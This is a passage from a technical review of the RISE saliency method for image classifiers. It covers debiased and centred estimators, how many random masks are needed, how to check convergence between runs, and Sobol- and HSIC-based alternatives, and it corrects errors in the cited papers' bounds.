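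The overall mean and p are the same for every pixel, so the two quantities always rank the pixels in the same order. Deletion scores, insertion scores and the pointing game use only that order or the position of the highest point, so they are the same for both quantities. The two orders could differ if the masks left some regions visible more often than others, because 1 − p would then vary over the image.

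The identity also explains why high keep probabilities produce flat maps. In the four-cell example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 shrinks the gap between relevant and irrelevant cells only because the factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The visible-minus-hidden difference for cell a meanwhile grows from 0.4 to 0.5, because b is visible more often and a adds more to the score when b is visible.

### Debiasing and centring

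Hatakeyama and colleagues, who already use a difference of this kind with colour masks, also proposed it for ordinary black masks and called it debiased RISE. They did so because the range of a plain RISE map depends heavily on the image. One of their traffic-sign maps runs from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550, so no fixed threshold can separate important pixels from irrelevant ones. They prove that the difference is zero for any pixel whose visibility never changes the score. In their ImageNet examples, the backgrounds of the debiased maps are close to zero, the areas around a drum and a suit are positive, and a heart-shaped weight and a necktie are negative. These are only a few selected images, but the behaviour follows from the definition.

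The implementation is a small change to the published formula. Each mask value m gets the weight

(m − p) / (p(1 − p)) instead of m/p

Multiplying this out shows that, for any given set of masks and scores,

debiased map = (published map − average of the recorded scores) / (1 − p)

Debiasing subtracts one number from the whole map and multiplies the result by another. This gives zero a meaning and makes maps of different images comparable, but it doesn't change the order of the pixels or the pattern of the noise. For the constant classifier with six masks, the cells with 1.2 and 0.6 become +0.6 and −0.6. A user would read this as strong evidence for the class in one place and strong evidence against it in another, even though the classifier had no preference. The proof that irrelevant pixels get zero applies to the average over all masks, not to a sample.

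Removing the noise requires centring the scores, which means subtracting their average before multiplying them by the masks:

S(λ) ≈ f̄ + [(f₁ − f̄)M₁(λ) + … + (f_N − f̄)M_N(λ)] / (N · p)

Here f̄ is the average of the recorded scores. With a constant classifier every bracket is zero, so the number of times a pixel was visible no longer matters. In general, the centred version has almost the same variance as the published formula, except that the distance between S and the overall mean takes the place of S:

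[v/p + (S − f̄)²(1 − p)/p] / N

Suppose the overall mean is 0.88. For the pixel with a visible mean of 0.9, centring the scores on the overall mean reduces the variance from 0.83/N to 0.0204/N, practically the same as dividing by the actual count. *Collaborative Heterogeneous Causal Inference Beyond Meta-analysis* (2024) proves a general version of this agreement. As the sample grows, the difference between dividing by the actual total weight and centring the outcomes on their mean becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. In that proof the centre is the mean being estimated, which for RISE would be each pixel's own visible mean. The single number f̄ differs slightly from that mean for the important pixels, which leaves the small term (S − f̄)² in the variance.

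To get both a meaningful zero and little noise, a user can centre the scores, then drop the f̄ in front and divide by 1 − p.

The same noise affects the colour maps of MC-RISE, where each colour covers a pixel in only a tenth of the masks. If every score is 0.9, a colour map made with the 8,000 masks that Hatakeyama and colleagues used has a typical error of about 0.035 at the centre of a cell, compared with 0.020 for debiased RISE with black masks. Centring would remove almost all of either error.

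Software handles the offset inconsistently. In the XAITK toolkit, xaitk-saliency's *RISEScoring*, which combines masks and scores, has a de-biasing parameter called p1. The documentation refers to Hatakeyama and colleagues for the method and recommends setting p1 to the probability used to generate the masks, but the default is 0. Their published weight is undefined at 0 because its denominator, p(1 − p), is zero. The code must therefore treat 0 as a special case or scale the map differently, and the documentation doesn't give the formula. With p1 = 0 the numerator m − p1 is just m, so the default probably produces a plain RISE map.

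xaitk-saliency's ready-made *RISEStack* turns debiasing on by default and passes its own p1 to the scoring component, although its documentation describes it as the original RISE method. Two people using the same toolkit and the same masks can therefore get maps in which zero means different things, depending on whether they used *RISEStack* or assembled the parts themselves. Anyone who publishes or thresholds values from such a map should report the debiasing setting.

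### Saliency misattribution

Saliency misattribution is Sakowicz's term for the credit that unimportant regions gain by appearing together with important ones. If a mask leaves a dog and a patch of wall visible, the high score for "dog" counts towards both. He considers the effect unavoidable in random sampling and writes that it diminishes as the number of samples approaches infinity and the map converges, but only one part of the effect diminishes this way.

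The part of the error that shrinks with more masks comes from chance. In a small sample, one irrelevant cell happens to appear with the important ones more often than another. This is why cells c and d received different values from the six random masks in the four-cell example. The score has a variance of 0.09 among the masks that leave c visible, so even when we divide by the actual number of those masks, the typical error for c is about 0.17 with six masks in total. It is 0.04 with 100 masks and 0.007 with 4,000.

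The other part is the overall mean score, 0.3 in that example. Using more masks evens out the values of irrelevant cells, but it doesn't remove this mean from them.

Sakowicz divides a picture into three cells, with a dog at the top, features of a cat at the bottom right and nothing relevant at the bottom left. As he raises p to 0.9, the dog's cell loses saliency and the bottom-left cell gains it, so the difference between them shrinks. The cat's cell gains less than the bottom-left cell. He attributes this to softmax, since showing the cat lowers the probability of "dog".

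One can reproduce this pattern without sampling. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.9 when the dog is visible without the cat, 0.5 when both are visible, and 0 when the dog is hidden. The table gives exact averages over all eight masks, which are the values an infinite number of samples would produce, with the visible-minus-hidden difference in brackets.

| Keep probability | Dog | Irrelevant cell | Cat |
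|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.86 (+0.86) | 0.086 (0) | 0.05 (−0.04) |
| **0.5** | 0.70 (+0.70) | 0.35 (0) | 0.25 (−0.20) |
| **0.9** | 0.54 (+0.54) | 0.486 (0) | 0.45 (−0.36) |

At p = 0.9, the irrelevant cell has 90% of the dog's saliency, and using more masks would not change that. Sakowicz writes that frequent co-occurrence makes it increasingly difficult for the algorithm to determine which cell contributes. But the exact visible-minus-hidden difference for the irrelevant cell is zero in every row, so the information is still there. The visible mean obscures it by multiplying each cell's difference by 1 − p, which is small, and adding a large offset.

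The dog's cell fades because the cat is visible more often and competes with it. Sakowicz also attributes part of the fading to the final multiplication of the map by 1/p, but this can't be right, because the multiplication only compensates for each cell being visible in a fraction p of the masks. Without it, the values would be p times the visible mean.

A map with so little contrast can still converge quickly. Sakowicz found that when masks hide less of a picture, the map converges sooner and repeated runs are more alike, but other quality measures get worse. In his extreme case, a p of 100%, the first mask gives the final map, which doesn't show where the important regions are. Lowering p widens the gap between the dog and the irrelevant cell, while extra masks only reduce the noise around it.

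His experiment with sliced goldfish shows the same offset. As he cut the most recognisable fish into pieces, the cells in the upper half of the map dimmed, although nothing in them had changed. He concluded that these cells were salient because they appeared together with the fish. In the formula, cutting the fish lowered the overall mean score, which lowered every cell's value.

### Corrections that change the weights

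Other researchers have tried to reduce this undeserved credit by changing how much each mask counts. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (2020) proposes SISE, which rescales each mask according to its size. A high score from a mask that leaves most of the image visible then adds less to each background pixel. SISE takes its masks, which vary widely in size, from the network's own feature maps, so it isn't a black-box method, but RISE can use the same weighting.

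In the four-cell example, dividing each mask's contribution by its number of visible cells lowers the saliency of the relevant cells from 0.5 to about 0.43 and that of the irrelevant cells from 0.3 to about 0.21. The ratio between them rises from 1.67 to about 2, but the irrelevant cells are still far from zero. With RISE's usual 49 cells, the effect would be smaller, because most masks at p = 0.5 leave between 21 and 28 cells visible and would get similar weights. Subtracting the overall mean is simpler and removes the offset completely.

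A different correction targets masked images that don't resemble anything the classifier was trained on. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that classifiers can be very confident about such inputs, and cite a digit classifier that gave 91% confidence to pure noise. Their RISE⁺ multiplies each score by an "inlier score" from 0 to 1 before averaging. The inlier score depends on how similar the masked image is to the known class it most resembles. It is 1 if this similarity is at least as high as for the intact photograph, 0 if it is no higher than for a completely covered image, and proportional in between.

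They report significant improvements for RISE, occlusion and LIME. The correction requires the network's internal features and an additional module trained on the same data, so it loses the main advantage of a black-box method. It also changes the quantity the map explains, from the classifier's score to the product of that score and the inlier score. Uncovering an irrelevant patch might make the image look more like an ordinary photograph and so raise the inlier score, even if the classifier's score stays the same. The patch would then receive credit that plain RISE would not give it after subtracting the overall mean.

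## How many masks are needed

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks empirically, using 4,000 per map for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Software defaults are in the same range. Noise falls only with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the noise takes four times as many model calls.

### A guarantee for the worst case

In *RELAX* (2021), Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues prove how many masks are enough for a given accuracy. Their method, a relative of RISE, scores a masked image by how closely the network's internal representation of it matches that of the intact image. This score lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, so the proof also holds for classifiers.

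For each pixel, RELAX averages the product of score and mask value over N masks. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so swapping one mask for another changes the average by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which for a plain average is the same as Hoeffding's, turns this limit into a statement about probability:

P(error at one pixel ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for N gives the bound:

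N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Wickstrøm and colleagues write that their 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of 99%, but their formula requires about 26,500. With δ = 0.01 the logarithm is about 5.3, which is then divided by 2 × 0.01². For 3,000 masks, the formula guarantees only an error below about 0.03. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) repeat the claim in the main text of the journal version of *RELAX*. The mistake probably did their maps little harm, since actual errors are much smaller than guaranteed ones, but the claim is a poor reason to use 3,000 masks.

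RISE needs more masks for the same guarantee because it divides by p. At p = 0.5, each mask can contribute up to 2 instead of 1, which doubles the error bound and quadruples the number of masks needed, to about 106,000. The 4,000 and 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used guarantee only that the error is within 0.051 and 0.036, respectively, at 99% confidence.

These figures are for a single pixel. To cover all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image at once, it is enough to limit each pixel's failure probability to 0.01/50,176. The number of masks depends on this probability only through its logarithm, so RELAX needs at most about 80,600. Even this is more than necessary, since neighbouring pixels have almost the same errors. Without the random shift, every pixel's value would be a weighted average of cell values, so getting the 49 cells right would be enough, and that takes about 46,000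 masks.

### How pessimistic the guarantee is

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it has to hold even for a classifier that returns 0 for half the masks and 1 for the other half. Most classifiers vary less than that, and the variance formula from the previous section uses the actual spread. An average over thousands of masks closely follows a bell curve, so its error stays within 2.58 standard deviations 99% of the time. The table applies both approaches to the two example pixels from that section, with p = 0.5.

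| Masks needed for an error below 0.01 with 99% probability | Visible mean 0.3, standard deviation of scores 0.2 | Visible mean 0.9, standard deviation of scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hoeffding, dividing by pN** | 106,000 | 106,000 |
| **Hoeffding, dividing by the actual count** | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| **Bell curve, dividing by pN** | 11,300 | 55,000 |
| **Bell curve, dividing by the actual count** | 5,300 | 1,300 |

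For the confident classifier in the right-hand column, the published formula needs about half as many masks as the worst case. Dividing by the actual count reduces the requirement to a practical number.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested their bound on 10 random photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with labelled objects. For each photograph, they averaged 10 runs of 10,000 masks each to approximate the exact map. The measured error was far below the bound at every number of masks. They attribute the gap to the bound's assumption that the similarity can fall to 0, which hardly ever happens because their masks never remove all the information in a picture.

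The target error has to be relative to the contrast in the map. An error of 0.01 exceeds the entire range of one of the traffic-sign maps by Hatakeyama and colleagues but would hardly be visible in another. The user learns the contrast only after running some masks through the model.

### A tighter bound from the observed range

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, tried to lower the requirement by using the range of scores that occurs in practice. They masked each of 1,000 photographs 1,000 times and ran the results through a ResNet18 network. All the similarities lay between 0.5 and 0.84. Their version of the bound multiplies the original by the width of this range:

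N ≥ (0.84 − 0.5) · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

They state that an error of 0.035 with 95% probability requires 1,258 masks, but the formula gives about 512. They may have left out the minimum, since using a factor of 0.84 instead of 0.34 gives about 1,265.

The proof also has a gap. RELAX averages the product of score and mask value, which is 0 whenever the mask hides the pixel, however high the lowest similarity is, so the range is 0 to 0.84. The number of masks required by Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the square of the range, so the corrected requirement is 0.84² times the original bound, or about 1,060 masks. The 1,258 masks are therefore enough, and so are the 1,000 that Wickstrøm and colleagues settle on after relaxing the error to 0.04. The weak point is the range, which they measured on one network and one collection of photographs and then used for ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

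The narrow range does help a program that divides by the actual count, because it averages only over masks that show the pixel. The number of such masks needed then scales with the square of the range's width, 0.34, and about 174 are enough for an error of 0.035 in the visible mean. At p = 0.5, that takes roughly 350 masks in total.

### Measured agreement between runs

A more direct approach is to compute the same map several times with fresh masks and see how much the results differ. Sakowicz did this for his 200 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is based on brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. The table shows his results for plain RISE on the 142 photographs with a single object, averaged over four grid sizes and two keep probabilities.

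| Masks | Similarity of repeated maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.125 | 0.616 | 76% |
| 250 | 0.982 | 0.111 | 0.639 | 83% |
| 500 | 0.991 | 0.105 | 0.651 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.098 | 0.661 | 85% |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.670 | 87% |

Increasing the number of masks tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, reduces the distance from perfect similarity tenfold, from 0.043 to 0.0043, as one would expect from a variance. Most of the improvement in the other scores also comes early, and they improve little after 1,000 masks.

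Saliency maps from separate runs can be nearly identical and still give different pointing game results. On the full set of 50,000 images with 8,000 masks, ResNet50 maps from separate runs had an average similarity of 0.9996. Yet the pointing game's average deviation across the three runs was 0.043, which implies that the runs disagreed on hit or miss for roughly 7 to 9% of the images. The pointing game depends only on the highest pixel in the map. If a map has two peaks of nearly equal height, a little noise can move the highest point from one to the other while the map as a whole barely changes.

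The number of masks needed also depends on the similarity measure. Sakowicz made seven reference maps with 50,000 masks each for several settings. On a 7 by 7 grid with p = 0.6, the maps had an SSIM of 0.995 and a pixel rank correlation of 0.998, but scored only 0.917 on a measure that compares the directions of their edges. Judging by SSIM therefore underestimates the number of masks needed for accurate fine outlines.

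Of the settings he varied, p had the strongest effect on how fast maps converge, followed by blur strength. This ranking comes from his search on two photographs, but p also affected convergence in the 200-image test. With 16 cells and 4,000 masks, the similarity was 0.9987 at p = 0.25 and 0.9996 at p = 0.5.

### A weather model, where 1,000 masks are too few

*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) applied RISE to Aurora, a Microsoft model that forecasts global weather. GeoXplain is a toolkit for displaying such explanations on a map. The score is a forecast value, such as the humidity over Zurich six hours ahead. Each mask blends one input variable, such as temperature, with a blurred copy of that variable, following a random grid of 18 by 36 cells that covers the Earth. The grid wraps around in longitude, so no seam appears at the date line.

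Two runs of RISE from different random seeds produced maps with a correlation of about 0.06 at 32 masks and 0.68 at 1,024, the smallest and largest numbers tested. Both runs used a centred estimator, so the low correlation can't come from the offset that inflates the noise of the published formula. The fine grid is a more likely cause. It has 648 cells, so 1,024 masks come to fewer than two per cell, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used about 160 per cell for ResNet50.

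One can predict the course of such a correlation. Each map is the exact map plus noise, and the variance of the noise is proportional to 1/N. If the noise is unrelated to the exact map, two independent maps of N masks each have a correlation of about

r = 1 / (1 + c/N)

where c is the number of masks at which the correlation reaches 0.5. The measured 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives c ≈ 480. The formula then predicts 0.06 for 32 masks, which is what Koprolin and colleagues measured. By the same formula, two maps would need about 9,000 masks each to reach a correlation of 0.95. Nobody has tested this extrapolation.

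Koprolin and colleagues also report a "self-correlation" that rises from 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. The same noise model gives a correlation of 0.30 between a run's map after 32 masks and its map after 1,024. The self-correlation therefore appears to compare each unfinished map with the final map from the same run. That comparison must end at 1.00 whatever the quality of the final map, so only the comparison between independent draws measures convergence.

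### Stable maps can still be wrong

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a map is any good. At p = 1 the agreement is perfect, but the map is flat.

Less extreme settings show the same conflict. In Sakowicz's test with 16 cells, maps at p = 0.5 were more repeatable than maps at p = 0.25, but their highest point hit the object in 71% of cases, compared with 77% at p = 0.25. Part of the improvement in repeatability may come from SSIM itself. A higher p gives flatter maps, and the small constants usually included in SSIM to prevent division by zero make two nearly flat maps count as similar even if their patterns differ.

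Blur involves a similar trade-off. Sakowicz compared plain RISE with VRISE, his variant with irregular cells, across many settings. Versions with weak blur improved the deletion and insertion scores more on average, but hardly any of them were also more consistent between runs.

Repeated runs use the same fill value, grid fineness and keep probability, so they share any distortion these settings cause, such as the fill effect that Brunke and colleagues found. Adding masks brings each pixel's value in the map closer to the mean score when that pixel is visible under those settings, but it doesn't make that mean a better explanation.

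Some randomness also remains however many masks are used. When Sakowicz let each VRISE run draw all its masks from one random layout of cells, the maps from different runs agreed very poorly, because each run converged towards the map for its own layout. With more than 100 layouts per run, the maps agreed almost as well as those from RISE.

In a different kind of check, Koprolin and colleagues replaced Aurora's trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps for three forecasts and five random seeds. The RISE maps lost nearly all their structure in all 15 runs. The maps therefore depend on the trained weights, which repeated runs alone can't establish. They say a trustworthy map must pass such a test, but passing doesn't make it scientifically valid.

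### Uncertainty for each pixel

A single number for the whole map hides the fact that some regions are noisier than others. RELAX produces a second map that shows, for each pixel, how much the scores vary over the masks that leave it visible. The program updates both maps after every mask. It keeps three numbers per pixel: the sum W of the mask values so far, the running mean R and the running sum of squares U. For a mask value m and a score s, it does the following:

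1. Add m to W.
2. Move R towards s by the fraction m/W.
3. Add m · (s − new R) · (s − old R) to U.

At the end, U/(W − 1) is the variance of the scores at that pixel. The procedure needs no extra model calls and does not store the masks, 8,000 of which would take about 1.6 gigabytes at ordinary precision.

RELAX's algorithm is a better basis for reimplementation than the formulas printed next to it, because it divides by W, the actual total of the mask values. The printed formula for the mean divides by N instead, so at p = 0.5 it returns only half the visible mean. The printed formula for the uncertainty measures the spread around this halved value, so a pixel can look very uncertain simply because its score is high.

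The variance that RELAX reports doesn't shrink as the number of masks grows, because it measures how much the scores vary from mask to mask, not the error of the map. Dividing this variance by the number of masks that show a pixel and taking the square root gives the typical error of the map at that pixel.

A high variance doesn't mean that the pixel's importance is uncertain either. In the four-cell example from the first section, the scores have a variance of 0.09 for all four cells, although two cells determine the score and two have no effect on it. The variance is high because the score depends on what else is visible.

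Wickstrøm and colleagues nevertheless use the variance in U-RELAX, which sets a pixel in the saliency map to zero if its variance is above the median for the image. They tested the maps with a faithfulness score, which measures whether a map agrees with a classifier's response to removing pixels. The score rose from 18.3 to 23.6 for a network trained with labels. It also rose for one of the two networks trained without labels, but fell from 21.3 to 18.3 for the other. Agreement with human-drawn object outlines fell slightly in every case.

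REPEAT tests whether a pixel is reliably important. If pixels above 2 count as important, a pixel at 5.6 ± 1.2 is as surely important as one at 5.6 ± 0.1, despite its wider spread. REPEAT computes 10 maps from about 1,000 masks each, marks the pixels in each map that are above that map's average, and counts how often each pixel is marked.

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether an image's total uncertainty can separate ordinary photographs from satellite images, which differ from the networks' training images. With ResNet50, REPEAT's uncertainty was almost always higher for the satellite images, while RELAX's was almost always lower. But REPEAT failed the test when the network was a vision transformer and the unfamiliar images were small pictures of clothes.

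REPEAT's uncertainty formula should count passes equally, but it weights each one by the pixel's value relative to the highest value in that map. It then computes the uncertainty as q(1 − q), where q is the weighted share of passes. A pixel that passes in all 10 maps, at half the maximum value each time, gets q = 0.5 and the highest possible uncertainty, 0.25. A plain count, which is what REPEAT was meant to measure, gives q = 1 and no uncertainty.

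### When to stop

A user doesn't have to fix the number of masks in advance. The following procedure adds masks until two independent maps agree, and wastes none of the model calls:

1. Draw masks in two separate streams with different random seeds, and keep a running map for each, dividing by the actual total of the mask values.
2. After every few hundred masks, compute the correlation r between the two maps. Correlation ignores any constant offset or scale, which suits RISE maps.
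3. Check the specific claim that the map is supposed to support, for example that the highest point lies on the left-hand bird, in both maps separately.
4. Stop when r has reached the target and the claim has held at two checks in a row. A single check can succeed by luck.
5. Average the two maps into the final one, and report the number of masks and r together with the settings.

The final map uses twice as many masks as either half, so it is more reliable than r suggests. Under the noise model above, its expected correlation with another map made from the same number of masks is 2r/(1 + r). This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they double its length. The square root of 2r/(1 + r) estimates the final map's correlation with the exact map. If the two halves correlate at 0.8, the final map should correlate at about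 0.89 with another such map and at about 0.94 with the exact map.

The same model also shows when adding masks is the wrong remedy. If two halves of 1,000 masks each correlate at 0.1, c is about 9,000, and a map would need about 171,000 masks to reach 0.95. This estimate is rough because a low correlation is itself uncertain, but it is good enough to rule out adding masks. In a picture like the goldfish photograph of Brunke and colleagues, where nearly every mask gets a high score, lowering p will help more.

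### Cost

A classifier's classes can all share one set of masks and model calls, but their maps can converge at different rates. The scores for "cow" and "sheep" have different means and spreads, so the user has to check convergence for each map that matters.

One map with 8,000 masks takes 8 seconds on hardware that runs ResNet50 on 1,000 images a second. Research that compares methods takes much longer because it needs maps for many images. Sakowicz's comparison of RISE and VRISE on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 2.4 billion network calls for ResNet50 alone, which would take four weeks at the same assumed speed. He ran the networks at half the usual numerical precision to save time. Scoring the finished maps takes much less computation, about 224 calls for each deletion or insertion score, since he changed the image 224 pixels at a time.

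Models with several kinds of input need more masks. Koprolin and colleagues mask one weather variable at a time, so explaining a forecast in terms of temperature, humidity and pressure-surface height takes three sets of masks. For forecasts several steps ahead, which require running Aurora once for every six hours of lead time, they omit RISE and offer only gradient-based methods.

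## Methods that need fewer model calls

Petsiuk and colleagues described the number of model calls as a weakness of RISE and left "intelligently sampling" fewer masks to future work. Drawing fewer random masks makes the maps less repeatable, as Koprolin and colleagues showed with their weather maps. Later researchers therefore changed the masks, the quantity the map estimates, or both.

Methods that need fewer model calls are usually compared with RISE at 8,000 masks, which makes the savings look larger than they are. Sakowicz found that RISE improves little after 1,000 masks. A new method that matches the 8,000-mask result with half the calls may therefore do no better than RISE with half the masks.

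### Sobol attribution: importance as a share of variance

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) score each image region by its share of variance instead of by the mean score when it is visible. Their method randomly dims the cells of a coarse grid, records how much the model's score varies, and calculates how much of that variation involves each cell. This share is called the cell's total-order Sobol index. Engineers and economists have long used such indices to find which inputs most affect a complicated model's output.

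The exact index for a cell is the variance of the score when only that cell varies, averaged over all settings of the other cells and divided by the overall variance of the score.

In the four-cell image from the first section, the score has an overall variance of 0.09. If b is visible, switching a on and off moves the score between 0.8 and 0.2, a variance of 0.09. If b is hidden, the score moves between 0.2 and 0, a variance of 0.01. These two variances average 0.05, so a has an index of 0.05/0.09, or 0.56. The index of b is the same. Cells c and d never change the score, so their indices are zero.

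The first-order index measures only a cell's average effect, without interactions. When cells are either on or off with p = 0.5, it equals the square of the visible-minus-hidden difference divided by four times the variance of the score. For a, this is 0.44. The remaining 0.11 (calculated before rounding) is the share of the variance that depends on a and b together.

The total-order index can therefore distinguish classifiers that RISE cannot. The first section described a second classifier that has the same RISE map and scores 1.0 with a and b visible, 0 with only one of them and 0.2 with neither. For this classifier, a has a total-order index of 0.76 but a first-order index of 0.24, so more than half of the variance comes from the interaction between a and b.

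### What variance leaves out

Variance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score. The next table illustrates this for p = 0.5, using the earlier example in which a cat in the picture lowers the score for "dog".

| | Visible mean | Visible-minus-hidden difference | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.93 |
| **Irrelevant cell** | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
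| **Cat** | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.14 |

RISE ranks the cat below the irrelevant cell, while the Sobol index ranks it above. Both rankings are correct, because the Sobol map marks everything that affects the score for "dog", while the RISE map separates what raises that score from what lowers it.

Fel and colleagues offer a signed version for this reason. It hides the cells of the intact photograph one at a time and gives a cell's index a minus sign if the score goes up. On their grid of 11 by 11 cells, this takes 122 more calls. The sign then reflects a cell's effect in the intact photograph, but the size of the index reflects its effect in heavily damaged copies, and these effects can be opposite. In the bull mastiff example, the snout lowered the score when the body was visible and raised it when the body was hidden.

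Dividing by the overall variance also hides how much the scores vary. A photograph whose scores vary only between 0.90 and 0.91 can have indices as large as one whose scores vary between 0 and 0.9. Anyone who uses such a map should report the variance with it, which requires no extra model calls.

### The estimator and its cost

Computing the index exactly would take far too many calls, so Fel and colleagues estimate it from pairs of masks that differ in a single cell:

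1. Draw two sets of N masks, A and B.
2. Score every mask in A and compute the variance V of these scores.
3. For each cell i, copy the masks in A but take the value of cell i from B. Score the copies, called C⁽ⁱ⁾.
4. Compute the index of cell i as

Σⱼ [f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / (2N · V)

5. Enlarge the grid of indices to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation.

Here f(Aⱼ) is the score of the image under the j-th mask of A. The factor of 2 appears because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance.

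With d cells, the method makes N calls for A, N for B and N for each cell, or N(d + 2) in total. Fel and colleagues use N = 32 and 121 cells, or 3,936 calls. Only the first-order index needs the scores for B. The published code for the total-order index collects them but never uses them, so a user could skip those 32 calls.

Each scored copy here contributes to the value of only one cell, whereas every call in RISE contributes to every pixel. Each cell's value is therefore estimated from only 32 comparisons, and the number of calls grows with the number of cells. A 22 by 22 grid would need 15,552 calls at the same N.

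### Evenly spaced, partly dimmed masks

Sobol attribution draws its masks from a low-discrepancy sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a space more evenly than random points, which form clumps and leave gaps. A simple one-dimensional example begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, with each new point falling in a gap. Averages of a function over such points usually converge faster than averages over random ones if the function is smooth enough. Fel and colleagues use a Sobol sequence, which is named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, as is the Sobol index, but either can be used without the other.

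Each mask cell has a value between 0 and 1, so masks dim parts of the picture by different amounts instead of only showing or hiding them. Fel and colleagues argue that this explores the classifier's response more finely. Partial dimming may also hide too little, since Sakowicz found that 40% of the original brightness was usually enough for a correct classification. Fel and colleagues' comparison with RISE changes the spacing, the dimming and the estimated quantity at once, so it can't show what each contributes.

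### Results against RISE

Fel and colleagues ran the pointing game on two photo collections with two networks. The unsigned version beat RISE in all four cases, by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, in about half the time (6.4 seconds per image against 13.2). The signed version beat the unsigned one in three of the four. They recommend the signed version for photographs with several kinds of objects, where hiding an object other than the target may change the score most.

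On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared RISE with 8,000 masks and the unsigned Sobol method with 3,936 calls:

| | Deletion, RISE (lower is better) | Deletion, Sobol | Insertion, RISE (higher is better) | Insertion, Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet50V2** | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.546 | 0.370 |
| **VGG16** | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.484 | 0.313 |
| **EfficientNet** | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.439 | 0.309 |
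| **MobileNetV2** | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.443 | 0.331 |

The Sobol method scores better on deletion by about 0.01 but worse on insertion by 0.11 to 0.18. Fel and colleagues put the insertion results in the supplement because insertion starts from an almost blank image, far from the original photograph. This objection is reasonable, but the main text alone gives too favourable an impression of the method.

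Halving the Sobol method's model calls to 1,968 hardly changed its deletion score for ResNet50V2, which at 0.123 was still better than the 0.127 of RISE. With 492 calls the score was 0.151, clearly worse than that of RISE, though Fel and colleagues call it competitive.

They also measured how quickly each method's map approaches the one it produces after 10,000 calls, using the rank correlation between the two maps on 500 photographs. Sobol attribution reached 0.80 after 1,000 calls and 0.97 after 7,000, while RISE reached 0.65 and 0.73 after the same numbers of calls. Part of this gap probably comes from avoidable noise in the published RISE formula, which Fel and colleagues give.

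Their evidence on interactions has a similar weakness. With ResNet50V2, the total-order index scored 0.121 on deletion and the first-order index scored 0.170, which they take as proof that interactions matter. But the first-order estimate subtracts one noisy number from another, and with 32 samples per cell, noise may explain some of the gap in scores.

### HSIC attribution: dependence between a cell and the score

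*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) rates each cell by how much the model's score depends on whether the cell is visible, measured with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). The rating is zero if the scores have the same distribution with the cell visible as with it hidden, and it increases as the two distributions get further apart.

The method draws n masks on a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell on or off with probability 0.5, and scores the n masked images. For each cell it then computes

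HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K and L are tables with one row and one column per mask. An entry of K is ½ if the two masks both show the cell in question or both hide it, and −½ otherwise. An entry of L is close to 1 if the two masks' scores are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. H centres L by subtracting its row and column averages. The trace (the sum of the diagonal) equals the sum of the products of matching entries of K and the centred L, so it is large if masks that agree about the cell also tend to get similar scores.

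HSIC is closer to RISE than it looks from its formula. If the entries of L were plain products of scores, HSIC computed over all masks would equal the square of the difference between the mean scores with a cell visible and with it hidden, divided by 8. The L that Novello and colleagues use also detects differences in spread. Suppose the score is always 0.5 with a cell hidden, and 0.1 or 0.9 equally often with it visible, depending on another region. The difference in means is zero, but HSIC is positive. Like the Sobol index, HSIC doesn't show whether a cell raises or lowers the score.

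HSIC can still miss a pure interaction. If the score is 1 when exactly one of two cells is visible and 0 otherwise, half of the scores are 1 whether or not the first cell is visible. HSIC is therefore zero for each cell, although their total-order Sobol indices are the highest possible. To detect such interactions, Novello and colleagues also compute HSIC for pairs of cells and subtract the two single-cell values. This requires no further model calls, since all 1,176 pairs use the same scores. In a photograph of a puma, the pair of cells on the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single cell, on the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose their photographs for illustration and note that not all images show significant interactions.

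### Cost and results of HSIC attribution

Novello and colleagues ran the method with 764 and with 1,536 model calls per image. The table shows part of their results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with times for ResNet50.

| | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, EfficientNet | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, EfficientNet | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
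| **RISE** | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.554 | 0.439 | 8.4 |
| **Sobol** | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.370 | 0.309 | 5.3 |
| **HSIC, 764 calls** | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.470 | 0.357 | 1.0 |
| **HSIC, 1,536 calls** | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.481 | 0.366 | 1.7 |

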